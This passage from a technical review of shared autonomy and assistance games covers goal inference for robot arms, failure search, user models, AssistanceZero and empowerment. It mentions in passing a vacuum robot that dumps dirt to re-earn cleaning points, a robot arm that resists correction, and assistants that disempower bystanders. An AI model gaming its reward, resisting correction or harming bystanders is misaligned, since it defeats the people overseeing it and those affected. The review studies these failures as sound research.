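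In a second experiment, 12 people pushed on the arm to correct it while it worked. When the corrections concerned a feature that the robot's model lacked, the robot ended up with a significantly better objective if it estimated β than if it used a fixed β. It still did not learn what people wanted, but it mostly avoided learning something false. When the model included the feature, the two versions did equally well. People also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β.

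What the robot should do with an input it can't explain depends on the task. A robot that works alone can largely ignore an unexplained push and carry on. In teleoperation, ignoring the input is not enough. If the belief stays even while the user heads for cup C, hindsight optimization still pulls the gripper straight ahead with a strength of 0.80. The assistance itself has to weaken. Bobu and colleagues suggest multiplying each cost by its β before averaging, which for hindsight optimization would mean minimizing

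Σ_g b(g) β̂_g Q_g(x, u, a)

Under the gradient rule, the pull would then weaken as confidence in every goal fell. They did not test this in teleoperation, and Zurek and colleagues tested confidence only with blending.

Low confidence can also have more than one cause. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a bad model of how people act. In the two-cup example, a user of modal control who wants cup A may first push straight ahead to (4, 0). The confidence in A is then only 1.33, not much higher than the 1.00 it reaches when the user wants cup C. Calculating the extra cost over only the motions that the current mode allows would remove this false alarm. A strong tremor has no such simple correction, and Zurek and colleagues note that very noisy steering toward a known goal may look like a new task.

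### A cost function that does not fit

In the coffee cup experiment, one objective was to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's cost function added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped at once and then stayed just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and the robot counted this natural motion as error. All 12 demonstrations together identified the objective, but a single one was often too ambiguous, and a robot that assists during the motion can't wait for 12 attempts.

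The clearest sign of a wrong cost function is that the user fights the assistance even when the system has the right goal. A builder can test for this by telling the system the goal. If the conflict remains, as it would have for one participant in the grasping study, neither the goal list nor the predictor is the cause. The builder can then fit the cost function to recordings of people driving the robot without assistance, or at least compare its best paths with theirs.

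### Searching for failures automatically

Some errors in a cost function show up only in unusual scenes, and a user study covers few scenes. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the search algorithm MAP-Elites to look for scenes and user inputs that make hindsight optimization fail. In the main experiments, a robot arm faced two or three bottles on a table, and a simulated user steered it toward one of them.

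1. The program generates 100 random scenarios. Each consists of positions for the bottles and a path for the user with five intermediate points, each up to 5 centimeters to one side of the straight line.
2. It simulates each scenario until the robot reaches the right bottle or ten seconds have passed.
3. It sorts the scenarios into a grid by the distance between the bottles and the size of the user's errors, and keeps only the slowest one in each cell.
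4. It picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly and returns to step 2.

The grid shows how large the user's errors can be before the method fails, and how that limit depends on the distance between the bottles. A search for only the worst case would be less informative, since it is easy to guess that a user who always steers the wrong way will fail. With two bottles and 10,000 scenarios, the search filled 63% of the cells. Random sampling filled 48%, and CMA-ES, a standard optimizer, filled 39%. Random sampling filled fewer cells than the search because random positions and errors mostly produce medium distances and medium total errors.

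As expected, the robot often went to the wrong bottle when the user's errors were large and the bottles were close together. Surprisingly, it also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood behind the other. The hand stopped at the front bottle on its way to the back one and stayed there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced both failures to two causes. The first was the shape of the cost function, which falls linearly within a fixed radius of each target. Suppose the radius is 10 centimeters, the maximum step cost is 1, and the hand is 2 centimeters from the front bottle and 15 from the back one. If the user gives almost no input during one update, the extra cost is 0.2 for someone who wants the front bottle and 1 for someone who wants the back one. Each update like this multiplies the odds in favor of the front bottle by about 2.2. Starting from even odds, five updates raise the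 probability that the user wants the front bottle to 0.98, which takes a tenth of a second at 50 updates a second. A pause near one target therefore counts as evidence for that target, unlike a pause far from all of them.

The other cause was that the simulated user gave only weak input near each point on the path, so a confident system could cancel it with its own motion. When the user pushed as hard as possible, the robot came free. A real user could therefore reach the back bottle, but only by pushing hard against the robot's motion. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a person at the joystick.

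Removing the linear part of the cost function made the robot reach the right bottle in both failures they examined. But that part also makes assistance fade near the target, so a less drastic fix is to make the radius proportional to the distance between the objects. They also suggest penalizing actions that would make the belief very confident and including a small probability that the user changes goals, but they tested neither.

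Simulating every scenario takes a lot of computation when the task is longer or two agents move separately. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how the person and the robot would behave, so that the search could screen scenarios without simulating them all. They found challenging cases in both teleoperation and a shared workspace, and reproduced failures with real interactions. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a general framework for such searches. In its example, a cooking robot passes a user study but later drops a pot of boiling water in someone's home because the stove is too far from the sink. A search can find this kind of failure only if the designer lets that distance vary, and it can find failures caused by the user's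 behavior only if the simulated user can behave that way.

### Users who make more mistakes, or different ones

If the rationality parameter is too high, the system infers too much from accidental pushes. Suppose the user in the two-cup example wants cup A and behaves according to the one-step model with β = 0.2. Their first push will be to the right, away from cup A, about 28% of the time. After such a push, a system that assumes β = 3 assigns almost all the probability to cup B, while one that assumes β = 0.2 continues almost straight ahead.

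When β is too high, the robot changes direction after a single push, and when β is too low, the system remains uncertain about the goal long after the user's steering has made it obvious to an observer. A builder can check for both errors with recorded trials in which the goal is known. When the system assigns a goal a probability of 0.9, that goal should be correct about nine times in ten. If it is correct less often, β is probably too high, and if it is almost always correct, β is probably too low.

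Changing β adjusts how many mistakes the model predicts, but not what kind. The noisily optimal user makes small mistakes more often than serious ones. But a person who breathes a little too hard into a sip-and-puff device may give the opposite command, and nothing in the device makes that mistake rarer when it is serious. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) presents a method that measures how each user's intended commands differ from those the device registers. The system then uses that personal model to infer what the user meant and correct the command.

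Users also differ in how far they anticipate the robot. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) represents this with a series of user models. The simplest user ignores the robot, as in the model of Javdani and colleagues. A robot works out its best response to that user, the next user works out a best response to that robot, and so on. During use, the system compares the actual motion with each user model's prediction, giving less weight to older errors. It then chooses the robot's action for the whole distribution over user models.

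In simulations of a standard control problem and a planar robot arm, this method performed better than acting on the most likely user model or averaging the robot's prepared responses. It has not been tested with real users, and it has the same limitation as a list of goals. Its probabilities cover only the prepared user models, so they add up to one even if the person behaves like none of them. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify behavior outside the prepared set.

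### Users who respond to the assistance

Suppose the gripper is at (4, 0) in the two-cup example and the belief is split evenly between the cups. The user pushes left toward cup A, and the gripper moves 1.76 units with the assistance. The user finds this too fast and pushes right once to slow it down. The user still wants cup A, but under the approximate user model that push counts as a move toward cup B, so the belief in A returns to 0.5 and the assistance stops.

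In the last part of his thesis, Javdani has the system learn such responses for each user. The method starts from a predictor of how the person drives alone and updates it as follows:

1. It looks at recordings with assistance and measures how often the user opposed the assistance and how much they relied on it.
2. It finds the user policy that reproduces these averages while staying as close as possible to the original predictor. Starting from that predictor means that the system needs less new data.
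3. For each possible assistance action, it simulates the next few moves of the user and the robot, and estimates the rest of the cost without further simulation. An action that is likely to make this user fight back therefore has a higher cost.
4. After each trial, it adds the new recording to all the earlier ones and learns again, because a change in the assistance also changes how the user behaves.

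Fifty-five people recruited online tested this in a grid world that imitated modal control. They moved a robot to a goal using one mode for left and right and another for up and down. A move took 80 or 240 milliseconds, depending on the square, and a mode switch added 800 milliseconds. The system could help only by switching modes. Each person did the task without assistance, with hindsight optimization using the ordinary predictor, and with hindsight optimization using the learned one.

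| Method | Average cost per trial | How often user and system undid each other's mode switch |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 35.7 | Does not apply |
| Ordinary predictor | 18.8 | 0.057 |
| Learned predictor | 18.1 | 0.033 |

All the differences were significant, but their sizes varied widely. Ordinary assistance cut the cost almost in half, while learning the user's response saved less than 4% more. The learned predictor had a larger effect on conflicts, which fell by about two fifths. Users didn't rate the learned version as significantly faster than ordinary assistance, and they felt less in control with it than with no assistance.

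Costs and conflicts also fell over time with the ordinary predictor, which didn't learn from each trial, so people were adapting to the system. Javdani's model uses only the last few moves, so it can represent a user who resists the robot but not one who gradually learns to trust it.

A user may also keep steering because they can't tell that the system has found the right goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes making the robot's motion legible, so that the hand's movement clearly shows the inferred goal. The user can then relax if the inference is right and correct it if it is wrong. When the system's belief is evenly split between two cups, a legible motion toward either one would give up the straight-ahead motion that serves both, so this repair suits cases where one goal is already likely. It could also make a missing goal a bigger problem, since the hand would move more distinctly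 toward the wrong cup, though the user would notice the error sooner.

### Users who change their minds

When a user changes goals, a model that assumes a fixed goal still counts their earlier inputs as evidence for the old one. Jain and Argall's filter corrects this, but a filter that responds quickly to a new goal also responds quickly to accidental inputs.

*Robot Trajectron V2* tests this with a monkey that steered a robot through a brain implant. When the robot had covered 40% to 60% of the distance to a target, the target jumped to another possible position. The monkey responded quickly, and the system followed the change. Trials without a jump served only to keep the monkey from expecting one, and the analysis left them out. The test therefore shows that the system can follow a real change of goal, but not how often it mistakes noise for one.

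### Finding the cause

A builder should check the detected positions before the user model, since the robot's pull toward a wrongly located bite can look like the effect of a missing goal. The builder should then replay recorded trials with the real goal added to the list. If this corrects the system's belief, the list was at fault. The last check is to run new trials in which the system is given the user's goal from the start. If users still fight the robot, the cause is probably the cost function or the way users respond to assistance.

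| Cause | How it shows | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is not on the list | The robot heads confidently for a listed goal while the user steers steadily elsewhere | Confidence is low for every goal until the real one joins the list | Return control to the user, then learn the goal |
| The cost function does not match the user's motion | The user fights the robot even when it has the right goal | Compare the model's best paths with unassisted driving | Fit the cost function to recordings |
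| The cost falls too far from an object | The robot stops at the nearer of two objects | Place one object behind the other, or search automatically | Make the radius proportional to the distance between objects |
| β is too high | The robot changes direction after single pushes | Goals with a belief of 0.9 are wrong more than one time in ten | Lower β or estimate it for each user |
| β is too low | The assistance stays undecided although the steering is clear | Goals are right far more often than their probabilities imply | Raise β |
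| The device alters commands | The same wrong commands recur with one user | Ask the user to give specific commands and compare them with the record | Model that user's errors with the device |
| The user responds to the assistance | The belief changes when the user brakes or lets go | Compare inputs toward the same goal with and without assistance | Learn the response, or show the user what the system has inferred |
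| The user changes goals | The robot keeps heading for the earlier goal | Confidence in one goal is high and then falls partway through | Allow for changes of goal in the belief update |

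## Shared autonomy as a test of assistance games

The shared autonomy POMDP is a simple assistance game, a cooperative game in which a user and a system share one cost function that only the user knows. Some researchers propose assistance games as a model for any machine that has to act on people's wishes without a full description of those wishes. Robot arms are convenient for testing the idea with real people because there are few possible goals and it is easy to see whether the user got the right cup.

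### Assistants that open doors and folders

The earliest models of this kind were for software. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that takes turns with the user and can observe everything except the user's goal. In one test game, the user walks through a grid of rooms to fetch something while the assistant opens doors. In another, the user looks for a folder on a computer and the assistant offers shortcuts.

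The assistant starts with a noisily optimal user model and adjusts it to the actual person over time. It chooses actions by hindsight optimization, for much the same reason as Javdani and colleagues. Fern and colleagues also tried searching a few steps ahead, which improved performance slightly but took much more computation.

When the goal is very uncertain, their assistant often does nothing. There may be no action that suits every goal, since opening a door helps only the people who want to go through it. By contrast, moving a fork toward the plate helps the user whichever of the three bites they want.

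People did substantially less work with the assistant in the two games. In the folder task, the assistant compared favorably with a program that other researchers had designed by hand for it.

### How hard the exact problem is

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) analyzed the model behind this work in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The model is called a hidden-goal MDP because only the user's goal is hidden. The user follows a known policy for each goal, and the policy doesn't have to be good.

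They proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any assistant can keep the expected cost of a task below a given level, even when the result of every action is certain. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

A made-up game with two switches illustrates the difficulty. The user sets the first switch on or off at random, and then the assistant sets the second. The user's goal is either to have at least one switch on or to have at least one switch off. The assistant gets no evidence about which goal the user has, but it can satisfy both by setting its switch to the opposite of the user's. With hundreds of switches and goals, finding out whether such a strategy exists can require an astronomically large search. The proof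 by Fern and colleagues uses games of this type.

Fern and Tadepalli call these games pathological, because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. A user who steers a fork toward a bite usually reveals much more, so the result doesn't mean that every feeding task is hard. But it does rule out an efficient exact method for all hidden-goal MDPs, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

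### When a greedy assistant makes few mistakes

Fern and Tadepalli obtained a better result for a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. In this model, the assistant offers help with one user action at each step. The user accepts the help if that action suits their goal, and otherwise ignores it without penalty. Regret is the number of offers that the user ignores.

The greedy assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still consistent with the user's actions. It offers the help that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Its expected regret is at most the entropy of the initial belief:

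E[regret] ≤ −Σ_g b₀(g) log₂ b₀(g)

In the proof, each mistake leaves only the goals that fit the user's action but not the assistant's offer. Together, these can't be more probable than the goals that fit the offer, or the assistant would have offered something else. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability on the list, and after n mistakes at most 2⁻ⁿ of the initial probability is left. The real goal g stays on the list, so n can't exceed −log₂ b₀(g). Averaging this bound over the goals gives the entropy.

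With eight equally likely folders, for example, the user ignores at most three offers, however long the task takes. On some problems with equally likely goals, every assistant must make at least half as many mistakes as the bound allows, so no method could do much better in general.

The bound doesn't apply to a robot arm. In the made-up two-cup example, one unit of motion toward the wrong cup adds 0.82 to the cost, whereas an ignored offer adds nothing. A noisily optimal user could also give any input for any goal, so no input rules out a goal. Aronson and Admoni's regret bound allows for such a user, but only for two goals and a single step.

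### Making the user a player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a player who also chooses a strategy. The paper addresses value alignment, the problem of making a system's objective match what people want. Its example of a bad objective is giving a vacuum robot points for cleaning up dirt, which leads the robot to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

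In their game, the cost depends on an unknown parameter θ, which can represent a goal, a preference or anything else that affects what the user wants. The user knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both incur the same cost. This gives the user a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can play optimally using only the current state, the robot's belief about θ, and the user's knowledge of θ. The game then reduces to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who tells the user which input to give for each possible θ. This POMDP has many more actions than the shared autonomy one. With three possible inputs and two cups, there are 3² = 9 sets of instructions for the user at each step. With ten cups, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

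An example from the paper shows why a user might act differently with a robot than alone. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the user and a staple 0.49. A user working alone would make two paperclips. If the robot considered every preference equally likely at first, it would conclude from this choice that the user clearly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the user. By making one of each, the user gives up only 0.02 but shows that they are nearly indifferent. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

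*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues that a system should learn the objective while acting, not beforehand. A system that expects more evidence can start with work that is useful whatever the user wants, such as moving straight ahead in the two-cup example, and postpone the rest.

### Fix the user and a POMDP remains

With costs, the value of a pair of strategies in an assistance game is

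J(π_H, π_R) = E[ C(x₀, u₀, a₀; θ) + C(x₁, u₁, a₁; θ) + … ]

where π_H is the user's strategy and π_R is the system's. Solving the game means choosing both to make J as low as possible. Two restrictions turn it into the shared autonomy problem:

1. Fix the user's strategy as a known policy π_H(u | x, θ). The user's inputs are then observations, θ is a hidden part of the state, and only the system has anything left to choose. What remains is a POMDP, a result that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit to Shah and colleagues.
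2. Let θ be one of a finite list of goals. The user's strategy becomes the user policy p(u | x, g), and the cost becomes C_g(x, u, a).

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore count the 2015 shared autonomy paper as a small assistance game. The order of moves differs slightly, because the players in the 2016 game act at the same time, while the shared autonomy system observes the user's input before it acts.

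The first restriction can only raise the lowest possible cost:

min over π_H and π_R of J(π_H, π_R) ≤ min over π_R of J(fixed π_H, π_R)

In the two-cup example, where only the system's action moves the gripper, the best pair of user and system strategies has a cost of 5. The user first pushes left for cup A or right for cup B, and the system then moves the gripper straight to that cup. If the user's fixed policy is to push ahead until the gripper reaches (4, 0), no system can achieve a cost below 7.

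### A user who teaches or expects help

To save those 2 units, the user and the system must agree on what a push means. After one push to the left, a system that models the user as noisily optimal and working alone assigns cup A a probability of 0.77, while a system that treats the push as a deliberate signal would assign it a probability of 1.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on this difference. A user and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, the user places the third, and the robot places the last. Each new block can go at the side or on top. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

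Suppose the robot assumes that the user acts as if alone and always picks a correct block. A user who wants an L could place either block, while a user who wants the first shape must place one at the side. If b is the initial belief in the first shape, a block at the side raises it only to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes an L. If the user puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes an L. The user can't get the first shape whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

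Their solution is a robot that expects the user to consider how a simpler robot would respond. A user who wants an L would then always put the block on top, so putting it at the side clearly signals the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward.

The drawback appears when the user doesn't follow the convention. For b = 0.2, and assuming that this belief is accurate, the chance of building the wrong shape is:

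| Robot's assumption | User acts as if alone | User teaches |
|---|---|---|
| The user acts as if alone | 20% | 20% |
| The user teaches | 40% | 0% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects teaching gives users more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. The table supports this for users who know the convention, because they can obtain either shape. Users who don't know it may be worse off. The paper has no human trial, so it is unknown whether people would discover the convention by themselves.

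Users who expect help also depart from the fixed model, as did the grasping participant who left one axis entirely to the robot.

People and systems may also learn to coordinate through repetition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents efficient learning methods for both players in repeated games. The methods are measured against a benchmark of about 63% of the value that the best pair of strategies would have achieved, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. The average shortfall from this benchmark shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players share a source of random numbers. A person who uses a feeding arm at every meal has many rounds to learn, but the guarantees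 also require the person to follow a suitable learning method.

### What people with robot arms can test

People using a real robot arm don't behave exactly as the model assumes, unlike the user in a proof. They also have to wait for the arm, push against it and undo its mistakes.

There is good evidence that assistance can help before the goal is clear. In the feeding study, entire trials with hindsight optimization took less time on average than blending took to start assisting.

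Results on whether the robot yields to correction are mixed. A simulated user who pushed as hard as possible could free the arm from the wrong bottle, but when a user corrected the fork's position, the feeding system pulled the fork back to a wrongly detected position.

Assistance based on a wrong model of the user's goal can be worse than no assistance. This happened in the VOSA study, where the baseline's list of possible goals left out the target. CASA avoided this by returning control to the user. That is safe, but it doesn't show that an assistant can still help when its model of the goal is wrong.

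### Where the comparison breaks down

Reaching for a cup takes seconds, has a few possible goals, and ends with a result the user can judge at once. If the robot arm brings the wrong cup, the user can usually try again. Human values don't come as a list of positions, and people may not recognize a mistake about them until years later.

The robot studies also assume that users know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a user who has to learn which options are good by trying them. The user's early choices are poor evidence of their preferences, so methods that assume noisily optimal choices can fail. A study with a robot arm could come closer to this setting by using unfamiliar foods, so that the user's choice of bite changed as they tasted them.

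Users can usually overpower the arm with the joystick or let go, a protection they may not have with other systems. The arm's designers also build a belief over goals into it, whereas a large neural network trained to do well on some task may not represent its uncertainty about the user's wishes in any comparable way. Success with the arm therefore supports the principle of acting under uncertainty about the goal, but it doesn't show that such a network would follow that principle.

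### A building game with far more goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether assistance games can work with many more possible goals. Their assistant helps a user build a house in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break blocks. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each position has ten possible contents. The goal is a house plan that only the user can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

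The cost of a step is

d(x′, θ) − d(x, θ)

where d is the number of blocks that someone would still have to place or break to finish house θ. A correct block therefore costs −1 and an incorrect one costs 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict the house and to build it from the same noisy score. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One neural network has four outputs:

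- the probability of each block type at each position, which serves as the belief about the goal
- a prediction of the user's next action
- a suggested action for the assistant
- an estimate of how well the rest of the task will go

During training, a tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and pick one, and the network learns from the results. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games such as chess and Go. Turning the search off after training didn't reduce performance, so the assistant can act from the network alone.

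Training the assistant requires a simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 house-building sessions, half of them with an expert helper, and compared eight user models. The two models based on near-optimal play built much faster than people did and predicted people's actions far worse than the models that imitated the recordings. One of the two approximated the noisily optimal user model, which may therefore be much less accurate in a long building task than in a short reach. The final assistant trained with a model that combined imitation and planning.

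The table shows results with that simulated user on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | Does not apply |
| Predicts and copies the user's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

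In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the assistant that imitated an expert, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in random order. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

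Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones too. The assistant yields to the user better than the robot arm does, because a correction changes what it does next as well as canceling one motion.

One weakness of the comparison with imitation is that the expert help came from only nine sessions. The study also didn't include another assistant that planned with a belief, such as one using hindsight optimization, so it can't show how much the search during training contributed. The user model is fixed here too, so AssistanceZero solves the POMDP and not the full game. It can still learn how people respond to help, because half of the recordings include a helper.

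### Helping without inferring the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that an assistant should increase the user's control over what happens next, whatever their goal. They measure control by empowerment, the largest amount of information that a sequence of the user's actions can carry about the resulting state:

E(x) = max I(u₁, …, u_T; x_T)

The maximum is over all probability distributions for the action sequence. If actions are deterministic, E is the logarithm of the number of states the user can reach in T steps. Someone with boxes on all four sides can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, and moving one box away raises it.

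Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in the center of a grid, surrounded by four boxes that only the assistant could move. The step counts leave out failed trials.

| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the real one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, without the real one | 55% | 3.30 |
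| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistant inferred the goal faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. In the failures, the assistant put a box on the real goal and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress. This happened even when the list contained every space, so a missing goal was not the only cause. A user model that treated waiting as evidence might have resolved some of these cases.

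Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could change their commands but could not see the flags. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so the copilot received a bonus for states from which ten random simulations ended in widely spread positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that had no bonus, a significant difference. They also found parts of the task easier with the bonus, but their sense of control did not differ significantly between the two copilots after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither copilot kept an explicit belief about the landing site, so the study doesn't compare empowerment with goal inference.

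The bonus worked because it favored slow, stable flight, which is useful for almost any landing. When Du and colleagues made it too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the landing. Spread is also an imperfect measure of control, because random disturbances can produce it too. On an open table, a gripper can reach about as many positions from one place as from another, so empowerment gives the system no reason to move toward the cups.

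*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant, which learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the user. Writing the predictable parts is like moving straight ahead in the two-cup example, because most of the user's likely goals usually require that code.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's empowerment, or degree of control. For example, a robot that moves a box out of its user's way may put it in someone else's. An assistant that infers its user's goal can cause the same harm if its cost function covers only the user.

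Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their failed grid trials, an assistant that switched to empowerment would have moved the box off the goal and let the person through.
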